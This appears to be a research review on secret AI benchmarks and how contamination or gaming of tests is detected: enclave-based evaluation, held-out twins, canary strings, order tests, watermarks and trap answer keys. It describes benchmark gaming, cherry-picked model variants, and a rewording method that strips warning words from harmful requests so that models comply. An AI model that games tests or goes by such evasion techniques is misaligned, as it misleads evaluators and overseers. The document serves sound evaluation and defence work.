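ARC Prize and FrontierMath have secret items, but they test capability, not safety. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, sets puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. The second edition of its benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, has public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models through their APIs, so it accepts some risk that developers will see these puzzles. It keeps the private set for a competition in which entrants submit their programs and the organisers run them without internet access.

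This arrangement matches each test set to its expected exposure. AILuminate has only one official set for both open and closed models, so a leak through one company's API affects everyone's test. Cruz and Aji (2026) point out in *LLM Olympiad* that developers can still over-optimise for the type of task even when the individual puzzles are private.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and it soon emerged that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known this. Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, that it should have pushed for more openness, and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train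 on the material. Epoch also arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer with access could still use test scores to choose between versions of a model, and outsiders can't check a verbal promise. The holdout is also small. If a model's true solve rate is 25% on both the 250 problems whose solutions its developer has and the 50 held-out problems, the standard error of the gap between its two scores is 6.7 points, so a gap of less than about 13 points could easily be chance.

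Withholding only the solutions protects FrontierMath more than it would protect AILuminate. A developer that obtains a research-level math problem without its solution still has to solve it. For a refusal test like AILuminate, a developer needs only the prompts to train a model to pass.

### A test in which neither side sees the other's secret

Trask and colleagues describe a way to test a closed model without showing the prompts to its developer or the weights to the evaluator. They used it to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts from AILuminate's reserve. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) was the evaluator, and the non-profit OpenMined provided the software.

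The method relies on a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so the company that owns the computer cannot read it. The chip can also issue an *attestation*, a signed statement of what software the enclave is running. The statement contains a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the software, which changes if anyone alters a single character of the code.

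The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the analysis code.
2. One of them rents the enclave. The only extra power this brings is the ability to switch it off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its attestation and checks that the software is what both agreed to run.
4. If their programs need to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test for practice.
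5. Both send their real code and data into the enclave through encrypted connections.
6. Each side reads the other's code and approves it. Either may black out trade secrets, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

Step 6 is necessary because the enclave runs any program it receives, including one that copies the prompts to the developer. The list of permitted functions lets the evaluator rule out such copying without reading every line of the program.

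In the pilot, the enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. The prompts, which no model had processed before, covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI held the encryption keys for the prompts and outputs, and its staff judged the responses. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own secret prompts about harmful content in the local context. Trask and colleagues mention two earlier uses of enclaves for testing: a 2024 trial with a small, old model and five rows of data, and a later evaluation of encrypted medical imaging models by MLCommons' medical testing platform in Google's cloud.

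Trask and colleagues admit that the pilot fell short of the full procedure. Gemini relied on some proprietary Google code that the team could not replace with open-source parts, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or restrict it to the agreed list. AVERI went ahead knowing this. Outsiders also could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system from its published source, because the build process needs private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

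These weaknesses add up because Google had so many roles. It was both the cloud provider and the developer that wasn't supposed to see the prompts, whereas the usual argument for an enclave is that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to conspire to break it. Using a rival's cloud would separate the roles, but Google would then have to trust the enclave to protect its weights on the rival's machines, and an outside party would still need to verify the attestation.

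The pilot also does not establish whether customers get the model that AVERI tested. A developer could upload a safer version than the one it sells, and the enclave would protect that version in the same way. One solution would be to publish a hash of the tested weights and have the public service attest that it runs the same ones. Safety filters outside the model would also need to be hashed and attested, since AILuminate grades a complete chatbot.

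Trask and colleagues report neither a score nor the number of prompts, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure but not about Gemini's safety. Half of the paper's 30 authors list a Google affiliation. The team cites a computing overhead of less than 5% and found that most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. That effort could fall as contracts and software become standard, but a leading model today may need many chips working together, a setup the team has not yet tried.

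### Sealed exams

Cruz and Aji propose a test that stays secret only until it is over. They model their "LLM Olympiad", which nobody has run yet, on school olympiads in mathematics and computing, where contestants know the rules but not the problems.

Organisers would invite outsiders to submit hard tasks, choose a varied selection and store it in an encrypted archive. They would publish the archive's hash before testing any models. Developers would have to commit to a final version of their model before the test. The organisers would run every model with the same software and afterwards release the tasks, the scoring code and the results.

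The hash protects against dishonest organisers. If they see a favoured model doing badly and swap ten hard tasks for easier ones, the hash of the archive they release will no longer match the one they published, and anyone can detect the change. But the hash can't show that the original selection was fair or that nobody leaked it. The organisers must also publish only one hash, because if they quietly published several, they could release whichever archive suited them.

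Freezing the models removes most of the problem of adaptive reuse, because developers don't see a score until it is too late to use it for their next attempt. A developer can still try many versions in private beforehand, but without the exam tasks it can't pick the version that happens to do best on them. Cruz and Aji also want to keep the types of task secret, so a developer wouldn't know whether to prepare for extraction, reasoning or something else. This addresses format learning better than AILuminate's random draws from one pool.

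Closed models remain a weak point because a developer could change the model behind its API during the exam or add tools without saying so. Cruz and Aji would repeat a few questions to catch unstable answers and report closed models in a separate, lower-assurance category. Testing through an API still exposes the tasks to the developer, but this matters less if the organisers are about to publish them.

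Publication is riskier for a safety test because a released set of attacks on chatbots could help real attackers, so Cruz and Aji suggest delaying or partly redacting sensitive material. An olympiad would also use up its tasks in one sitting, and the organisers would need an entirely new exam each time. AILuminate, by contrast, can use its 12,000 official prompts for several years if they stay secret. The olympiad format is therefore better suited to an occasional major test than to checking every new release.

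### Trusting a test that nobody can see

Secret tests can contain mistakes that outsiders would have found. Cruz and Aji cite GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. On the original version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors. Vendrow and colleagues then removed faulty problems, and on the corrected version Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude. They could correct the set because its problems were public. If GSM8K had been secret, the two models might still look equally good.

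MLCommons replies that the method should be open even if the prompts are not. It publishes its hazard definitions, its guidelines for judging responses and a sample of prompts, and it plans to publish its criteria for retiring prompts. With this information, an outsider can object that the hazards are badly chosen, that the sample prompts don't sound like real users, or that the pass mark is too low. Truong and colleagues, in their work on private benchmarks, recommend much the same division between open methods and private prompts.

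Outsiders cannot find a mislabelled prompt or a grader that misreads slang by reading the public design. In its 2026 plan, MLCommons cites an estimate that disagreement between graders over individual items accounts for 44–61% of the variation in safety measurements. It intends to have people review the hardest cases and to report how much of the test they have checked. An evaluator could go further and let a few outside experts inspect the secret prompts under a non-disclosure agreement. It could also publish retired prompts so that outsiders can check old results, although each batch would show developers what the test tends to look like.

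Some of the people who run secret tests have a stake in the results. The AILuminate paper has authors from Meta, Google, NVIDIA and other AI companies, and companies that sponsored the benchmark could choose to have their models included in the first published results. AVERI, which judged Gemini's answers in the double-blind pilot, had helped define AILuminate's hazards. None of this shows that anyone favoured a model, and people who build AI systems often know best how those systems fail. But readers can't check secret prompts for favouritism.

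MLCommons answers that its directors have a legal duty to its mission, that several suppliers write the prompts, and that there is "little to no long-term incentive to 'cheat' the benchmark". The first two points are somewhat persuasive. The third is hard to reconcile with Meta's testing of 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, or with MLCommons' own threat of permanent bans. Cruz and Aji propose a more practical safeguard, in which different groups set the rules, choose the tasks, run the models and write the report. They would also bar task writers from entering models in the same round unless a strict barrier separates the two activities.

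### What officials ask for

NIST recommends that evaluators disclose everything they can without giving away the held-out items. An evaluator that cannot publish transcripts of a model's answers can still describe the settings it used and how it searched the transcripts for cheating. NIST also advises designers to close loopholes in their tasks and tell the model clearly what is allowed.

This is guidance, and NIST sets stricter rules for its own GenAI challenges, a series of public competitions. Participants may not train or tune their systems on data that NIST has released. They also may not share the data, and they must stop using it when the challenge ends.

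The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their legal duties. It calls for model evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A score inflated by contamination would lack internal validity because it does not measure what the test is meant to measure. The code sets no minimum size for a held-out set and no timetable for replacing one.

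Developers that sign the code agree not to train on the inputs and outputs of tests that outside evaluators run through an API, unless the evaluators give permission. This covers the most likely route for a leak, but outside evaluators can't see a developer's training data, so they have to trust the developer to keep the promise.

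## Score comparisons: how far public results exceed held-out ones

Outsiders without access to the training data can find signs of leakage by comparing scores on public and held-out items. But most public tests have no held-out set, so someone has to write new items years later and show that they are no harder than the old ones.

### Building a twin after the fact

Haimes and colleagues call such a set a *retro-holdout*. They built one for part of TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. An item of this kind asks how to get rid of a skunk's smell, and the wrong answers include a bath in tomato juice. Their procedure has four steps:

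1. Study the original test, including its topics, sentence patterns, biases and mistakes, all of which the new set should reproduce.
2. Draw an original item at random and write a new one with a similar topic and structure. Language models may not help with the writing, and the new item may not mention anything that happened after the original test came out.
3. Compare the two sets in four ways, and revise the new items until no comparison finds a statistically significant difference.
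4. Score current models on both sets and subtract.

| Comparison | Result if the sets match | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Models older than TruthfulQA answer both sets | Equal scores | Differences of 1.2 to 3.3 points |
| A small language model learns to tell the sets apart | 50% correct | 53.7% correct |
| People pick the new item out of three | 33.3% correct | 31.3% correct |
| Software measures how similar in meaning the items in each set are | Equal, apart from chance | No significant difference |

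The method doesn't work for every test. TruthfulQA includes some items only because a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, got them wrong. That version is no longer available, so nobody can filter new items in the same way, and Haimes and colleagues had to leave the filtered items out.

In a test of 20 models, some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public items than on the held-out ones. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. An earlier study had hidden one wrong answer in each TruthfulQA item and asked these three models to fill it in. Mistral 7B, which had the smallest gap, reproduced the exact wording most often, and GPT-3.5, which had the largest, did so least often, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

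The difficulty check is the weakest part of the method, because models older than the test are also much less capable. Haimes and colleagues compare this to giving a primary school pupil two mathematics exams, one with university questions where the other has secondary school questions. The pupil would score about the same on both. The check's margin of error was also as wide as 8 points for one model. A slightly harder held-out test is therefore unlikely to explain a 16-point gap, but it could plausibly explain a gap of 3 or 4 points.

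Haimes and colleagues conclude that developers will game tests if nobody oversees them. But the gap they found between public and held-out scores can't establish intent, since accidental contamination could also produce it.

### GSM1k and the models that had memorised

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8K, the public set of school mathematics problems. Annotators wrote 2,108 problems, working from three GSM8K examples with a given number of steps. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. After a quality audit and a final cut to match the size of the answers in GSM8K, 1,205 problems remained.

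The new GSM1k problems seemed comparable to the old GSM8K ones. Annotators asked to find the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Haimes and colleagues later applied their own checks to the 50 problems that Zhang and colleagues had published. A small language model could tell these from GSM8K problems slightly more often than chance, which suggests that it is hard to write new problems that match the old ones exactly.

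Zhang and colleagues had to send the problems to commercial models through APIs, so they held back a few approved problems in case the set leaked.

Models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on the public GSM8k. (Haimes and colleagues quote 13%, from an earlier version of the GSM1k paper.) Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, whatever its size. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no gap, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

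To test whether memorisation caused the gaps between public and held-out scores, Zhang and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8K. Models that were more likely to generate it tended to have larger gaps, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Memorisation therefore explains some of the differences between models but probably not most of them.

The models with large gaps could still do mathematics. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap. Its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that a strong enough model solves new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. If so, the lack of a gap is only weak evidence that GSM8K was not in the training data.

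That might also explain why Haimes and colleagues found a gap for GPT-4 when Zhang and colleagues found almost none. A model can apply a method for solving arithmetic problems to new ones, but knowing the truth about skunks doesn't help it answer questions about other popular myths.

Both twins are now too old to test current models. Haimes and colleagues consider theirs valid only for models whose training data end before January 2024, when parts of it went online. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish all of GSM1k by June 2025. A model from 2026 may have trained on both the original and the twin, in which case a gap of zero would be little evidence that its public score is not inflated. More recent comparisons use safety prompts and show much larger gaps, but the two sets are less carefully matched.

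### How many copies it takes

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much leaked text a model needs before its score rises, which neither twin shows. They trained dozens of small language models from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

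With ten or fewer copies of the test, the models did about as badly as those that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell to almost zero, so these models had only learned to recite solutions.

One hundred copies of MATH made up about 2% of the largest model's training text, since MATH contains about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model trained on about 6.9 billion. Reaching 2% of a 10-trillion-token training set would take about 140,000 copies. However, larger models need fewer copies to memorise a text, so the experiment does not give a threshold for leading models. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that the numbers may change with scale.

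A leak can also affect a model well before its score changes. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the probability that each model gave to the correct solutions. In almost all models, a single copy of the test in the training data raised this probability above the limit they estimated for unlimited training on clean text. They extrapolated that limit from very small models, but the comparison suggests that a score gap is a late sign of contamination.

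Later training can hide evidence of contamination. Extra training on fresh text diluted the effect of the copies. The researchers also fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a narrower set) on MATH's separate training problems. This helped models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test, but models that had seen more became worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because they forgot what they had memorised. If a test score falls after fine-tuning, the effect of contamination may therefore be fading.

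The experiment also suggests a check that needs no twin. Language models have a setting called temperature that controls how randomly they choose each word. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little contamination, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. An evaluator could run a suspect model at both settings and see whether its score falls by much more than half. This would probably work less well on a refusal test, because refusals are short. In the largest model, at 316 copies, the higher temperature cut accuracy by about 45% on short solutions and almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of model size and number of copies, and used only one mathematics test, so an evaluator would first need to try the check on models whose contamination is already known.

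### Publishing only the best variant

A developer can also raise its public score without leaked items by publishing only the best of many variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 private Meta variants on the main Chatbot Arena leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the Arena, and they tried the tactic themselves. They entered one model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between the two entries. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

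LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two identical entries have overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. It also objects that the researchers' simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. The simulation is a poor guide to the size of the gain, since *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

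Judging by the real entries, the figure is probably in between. Their margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% margins, the luckiest of 27 identical entries would initially score about 21 points too high.

LMArena's better argument is that the Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release. These new votes work like a held-out set, and enough of them will remove the part of the score that came from luck. But they do not correct for a variant that wins by appealing to voters' tastes, for example with flattery, because new voters may share those tastes. LMArena considers it good that developers can use the site to find their best model, which is reasonable as long as the votes measure what the model's users need.

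In its first reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model that the developer releases. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on his blog that this did not address the cherry-picking and kept the scores of discarded variants hidden. LMArena later promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. It also promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had asked for more, including publishing every variant's score and limiting developers to, for example, three variants at a time.

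Developers that enter many variants also collect more of the voters' prompts. The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. In its experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as the judge, so the result does not show that the model would win more human votes. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but practice on the test task can help a model even if no prompt repeats, so a held-out set of similar prompts might show no gap.

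### Gaps on safety prompts

Most of the careful evidence comes from capability tests like GSM8K. TruthfulQA is relevant to safety, but it tests knowledge and not refusals.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is a safety test that included a held-out comparison from the start. It gives agents simulated tools and malicious tasks, such as ordering a fake passport, and scores how much of each task they complete. Of its 440 tasks, 264 form a public test set, 132 form a private one, and 44 are for tuning. The researchers run the private tasks only on their own cloud copies of models, which do not send the prompts back to the developers. They plan to use the private set to track contamination.

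The set is small for comparing public and private scores. The 440 tasks are variants of 110, so the private set contains only about 33 distinct tasks and the public set 66. If a model completes about half the tasks in each, the gap between its two scores would have to exceed roughly 20 points to be distinguishable from chance.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also argue that memorising the public tasks would do little to help anyone cheat, because the grading is complicated. That holds for completing the tasks, but a developer that wants a low harm score only has to train the model to refuse them. Each task has a harmless counterpart, though, which helps to catch blanket refusals.

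Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared known requests with reworded versions of the same requests. They removed words with obvious criminal or violent associations and tried to keep the intent. A language model then judged whether each answer was both unsafe and practical. The average results for ten models, which included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, were:

| Set of harmful requests | Unsafe answers, original wording | Unsafe answers, reworded |
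|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% |

These gaps are very large, but they are weak evidence of leakage. Golchin and Wetter deliberately made the reworded requests harder to recognise, so they are not a twin of the originals. The models may have refused the originals because they had trained on them, or because they refuse almost anything that contains warning words. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by changing everything in a request except those words. If the models still refused, the refusals would not be due to memorised sentences. The judge adds further uncertainty, because rewording may make some requests less harmful, and any answers it wrongly counted as unsafe would widen the gap. Even so, anyone who had relied on the 3.9% figure would have learned little about how the models treat people who avoid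 incriminating language.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrails, separate models that screen requests before they reach a chatbot, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points. Young suggests that the guardrails had been trained on the public prompts.

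The two sets differ in other ways too. About half of the new prompts present a harmful request as research or corporate work, whereas many of the public ones are attacks that people used against chatbots in 2022 and 2023. About 40% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guardrail that allowed every harmless prompt and caught half the harmful ones in both sets would score about 16 points higher on the public set, even without any leakage.

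This difference in mix explains very little of Qwen3Guard's result. Even if it passed every harmless prompt in the public set, it must have caught about 85% of the harmful ones to score 91%. It failed on the new prompts either because it had never seen them or because their pretexts were better. Granite's small gap isn't reassuring, since Young found that this guardrail sometimes produced harmful content instead of blocking the request.

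*GuardNet* (2026) reports a still more extreme case. A detector called protectai-v2 got a perfect F1 score of 1 on a test that overlapped with public data, and 0 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a collection published after the detector's release. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, and a score of 0 means the detector caught no attacks. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorisation. But JailbreakBench contains plain harmful requests, which a detector designed to spot attempts at manipulation may not treat as attacks. The score of 0 is at least as consistent with this change of task as with memorisation.

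Young counts JailbreakBench among his public prompts, while *GuardNet* treats it as unseen. Both can be right, because a benchmark is held out only from models that finished training before its release.

### What a gap can and cannot establish

A harder twin should lower every model's score, so comparing models helps to distinguish it from leakage. On GSM1k, Phi and Mistral models lost points but most leading models did not, which suggests leakage. In Golchin and Wetter's comparison, the effect appeared in all ten models, which suggests that the rewording caused it, although every developer could also have trained on such well-known requests.

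This comparison works best between models with similar public scores, because a harder set does not lower every model's score by the same number of points. Under the simple item response formula that exam boards use, an increase in difficulty that lowers one model's score from 95% to 92% would lower another's from 70% to about 59%. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared models that had done about equally well on GSM8K.

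A different mix of topics can also look like leakage. If the new set has more questions about cybercrime than the old one, a model that is weak on cybercrime will score lower on the new set even if it has seen neither. The evaluator can check for this by calculating the score gap separately for each topic.

The absence of a gap between public and held-out scores does not rule out format learning. In TruthfulQA, "I have no comment" is almost always the correct answer when it appears among the options. A held-out set that faithfully matches TruthfulQA has to copy this quirk, so a model that has learned to pick that answer will gain equally on both sets.

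Near-copies within a test can also hide leakage. AdvBench has only 520 requests, and Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% are nearly identical to another request in the set. Suppose an evaluator randomly publishes half of such a test and keeps the other half secret. If a secret request has one near-copy, there is about a one in two chance that the copy is public. If it has three, the chance that at least one is public is about seven in eight. A developer that trains on the public half would then be training on near-copies of much of the secret half, and the two scores could rise together. The evaluator can prevent this by keeping all versions of a request in the same half.

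An evaluator can learn more by writing two new sets of prompts, one that closely matches the public set and one that covers the same hazards in different wording and layouts. Suppose a model responds safely to 95% of the public prompts, 94% of the matched set and 60% of the varied set. The first two scores give little sign that exposure to particular prompts inflated the public result. The drop to 60% could mean that the model relies on the usual format, or that the varied prompts are harder to recognise as harmful. The evaluator could mix the two new sets and ask people who don't know which set each prompt came from to mark the harmful ones. If they recognise the harmful prompts equally often in both sets, reliance on the format becomes the more likely explanation.

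## Experiments with traps that reveal leaked or gamed tests

A score gap is a late sign of leakage, and evaluators need a second, matching set of questions to measure it. A trap can give an earlier and more specific signal because evaluators plant it for one purpose and know how a model should respond if it hasn't seen or gamed the test. The evidence is strongest for traps that detect leaked files and weakest for methods that detect deliberate underperformance.

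### Canary strings

Canary strings began as a way of measuring what models memorise by accident. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news and trained a small language model on it. They then calculated the probability the model assigned to the sentence with each possible nine-digit number. The planted number ranked first, about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

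An evaluator can use the same method on a test file:

1. Generate 1,001 random strings of the same form. Put one in the file and keep the other 1,000 secret.
2. When a suspect model comes out, calculate the probability it gives to each string.
3. Find the planted string's rank.

A model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer the planted string, which will therefore rank first only about once in 1,000 times. Researchers usually convert the rank into a measure called *exposure*:

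exposure = log₂(number of strings) − log₂(rank)

With 1,000 secret strings for comparison, exposure is about 10 if the planted string ranks first and about 8 if it ranks fourth. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) gives a value of about 1 for a string the model has not memorised.

Asking a chatbot to recite the string is a cruder check because, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out, a string can rank first without the model ever producing it. The number of copies needed to extract a string also varies. Carlini and colleagues trained two models with different settings to nearly the same accuracy, but one memorized a canary much better than the other. With one of the settings, nine copies were enough to extract it.

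Recitation has nevertheless produced the best-known cases, because it requires no access to the model's probabilities. BIG-bench, a public collection of tasks from 2022, has a canary string in its files. According to jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without chat training, both reproduced the string. GPT-4-base also reproduced large portions of the code for four of 19 tasks. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that Claude Opus 3, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can also reproduce the string.

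If a model without web access reproduces the canary string, the string was in its training data, but the test questions may not have been, because people quote the BIG-bench canary in blog posts and many other benchmarks have extended it to make their own. The code that GPT-4-base reproduced is much stronger evidence of leaked questions than the string.

*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers from the recited canary string that Google probably trained on a broad range of benchmark data. But Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company does not filter out documents with canary strings and instead looks for the text of the benchmark questions, so the string could also have remained after the filter removed every question.

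The two kinds of filter miss different things. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that a search for known questions will miss benchmarks Google didn't think of and discussions of an answer that never quote the question. In a reply to the post, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini contends that Google's filter is stronger because it also catches questions copied without the string. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* sensibly recommends using both.

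This dispute leaves out an advantage of using a canary with a held-out set. A developer can't search its data for questions it has never seen, but it can search for the canary string, which the evaluator can share without revealing anything about the test.

However, the canary is easy to defeat as a detector. A developer can delete the string and train on the questions, or someone can paste the questions into a forum without it. A model that shows no sign of having seen the string may still have trained on the test. An evaluator can trace leaks by giving each supplier and partner a file with a different string. If a model assigns one of these strings an unusually high probability, that string also identifies the copy that leaked.

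*BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for rating benchmarks, awards up to 15 points for using canary strings or encryption consistently, and up to another 15 for including a task that checks whether a model has trained on the test.

### The order of the questions

The order of a test's questions can serve as a canary without anyone adding anything to the file. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) observe in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* that most tests would be equally good in any order. A model should therefore assign the published order a higher probability than a random one only if it has seen the test.

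The simplest version of their test compares the published order with, say, 99 random shuffles. A clean model will give the published order the highest probability by luck one time in 100. To get stronger evidence without millions of shuffles, Oren and colleagues cut the file into about 50 short runs of questions and shuffle the questions within each run. They check whether the published order is more probable than the average shuffle across the 50 runs. If the published order was random, the false-alarm rate is close to the level the evaluator chooses.

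To see how many copies of a test set must be in the training data before the order test detects it, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens, mixed with ten test sets. The order test missed all three sets that appeared once and caught all seven that appeared ten times or more. Even the weakest of those seven results would occur by chance only about twice in 100 billion trials. In further runs with one to seven copies, the threshold was about four.

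Oren and colleagues then tried the method on public models, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, and found little sign of widespread leakage. The strongest evidence of leakage was for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The p-value was 0.001, meaning a clean model would have a 0.1% chance of giving a result at least that extreme. But they ran about 30 such tests, and even if every model were clean, there would be about a 3% chance of at least one p-value that low.

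The order test is likely to give false alarms when the published order is not random, for example because similar questions are grouped together. Oren and colleagues found this problem in MMLU, a broad knowledge test made up of 57 files. The order test flagged 14 of them for two models that could not have seen them, one trained only on biomedical text and the other older than MMLU. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the order test on multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model it tried except the Gemma base model. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how the benchmark files were originally ordered.

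An evaluator can avoid this doubt by shuffling the questions before release and saying so. The method still works only if the leaked copy keeps that order. A developer can defeat it by shuffling the file again. It can also fail when prompts leak one at a time through a developer's logs, because they may never appear together in the training data.

### Watermarked questions

A watermark can survive shuffling because it is in the wording of each question. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) have a language model rewrite every question before the test is released. At each step, a secret key and the two preceding tokens select a random half of the vocabulary as "green", and the software nudges the model towards green tokens. The rewritten question "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?" looks ordinary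 even though 73% of its tokens are green.

To check a suspect model, the evaluator feeds it the questions and records the token it ranks most likely at each position. About half of a clean model's predictions should be green, since it has no information about the key. In one of the experiments, 53% of about 47,000 predictions were green, which is 13 standard deviations above chance.

Sander and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens that included between 0 and 16 copies of three watermarked tests:

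| Copies in training | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4.3 points, p = 0.001 | +3.1 points, p = 0.06 | +5.1 points, p = 0.000002 |
| 8 | +9.5 points, p = 0.000003 | +9.9 points, p = 0.00003 | +10.2 points, p < 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2 points, p < 10⁻¹² | +24.9 points, p < 10⁻¹² | +23.5 points, p < 10⁻¹² |

The watermark therefore becomes detectable at about the point where the leak starts to matter. ARC-Challenge is the smallest of the three tests, which explains its inconclusive result at four copies. In smaller models, the same number of copies raised the score less and left a weaker trace, but for a given rise in score, the evidence was about as strong as in larger models.

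These results used a strong nudge. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which proposes a competing method based on watermarked rewordings, tried a weaker nudge and four copies of each test. The new method detected the leak, but Sander and colleagues' method did not. The competing method's developers ran this comparison, but it suggests that four copies is near the limit of what the older method can detect.

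The evaluator also needs to run the model on the questions and see its predictions at every position. For a closed model, the developer would have to run the check itself. The method works best if the suspect model divides text into tokens the same way as the model that rewrote the questions. A determined developer can reword the questions again, or arrange the training so the model learns only the answers. Sander and colleagues say they designed the method mainly for accidental contamination.

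### Planted answers and audit items

Examiners of human candidates often face the simpler problem of stolen or bought answers. One defence is to let a false answer key circulate that is right on most items but wrong on a few trap items. Candidates who know the subject will mostly answer the trap items correctly, while those who rely on the key will give the planted answers.

Suppose a test has 20 trap items, and an honest test-taker has a 10% chance of picking the planted answer on each. The chance of exactly j matches is

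C(20, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9²⁰⁻ʲ

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of 20. Adding this up for 8 to 20 matches gives about 0.0004. An honest test-taker will therefore match the false key eight or more times in only about 4 tests out of 10,000. A cheat who copies the key on half the items and answers the rest honestly will reach eight matches about 94% of the time.

This calculation is very sensitive to the 10% figure. If the planted answers are common misconceptions that honest test-takers choose 20% of the time, eight or more matches occur in about 3% of honest tests, nearly 80 times as often as at 10%. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. An evaluator should therefore choose the planted answers at random from the wrong options and measure how often models trained before the false key existed choose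 those answers.

A capable model may also detect that the key is wrong and not use it, so the trap is most likely to miss cheating by the most capable models. Harder questions make models more likely to rely on the key, but models that don't cheat will also get more of them wrong.

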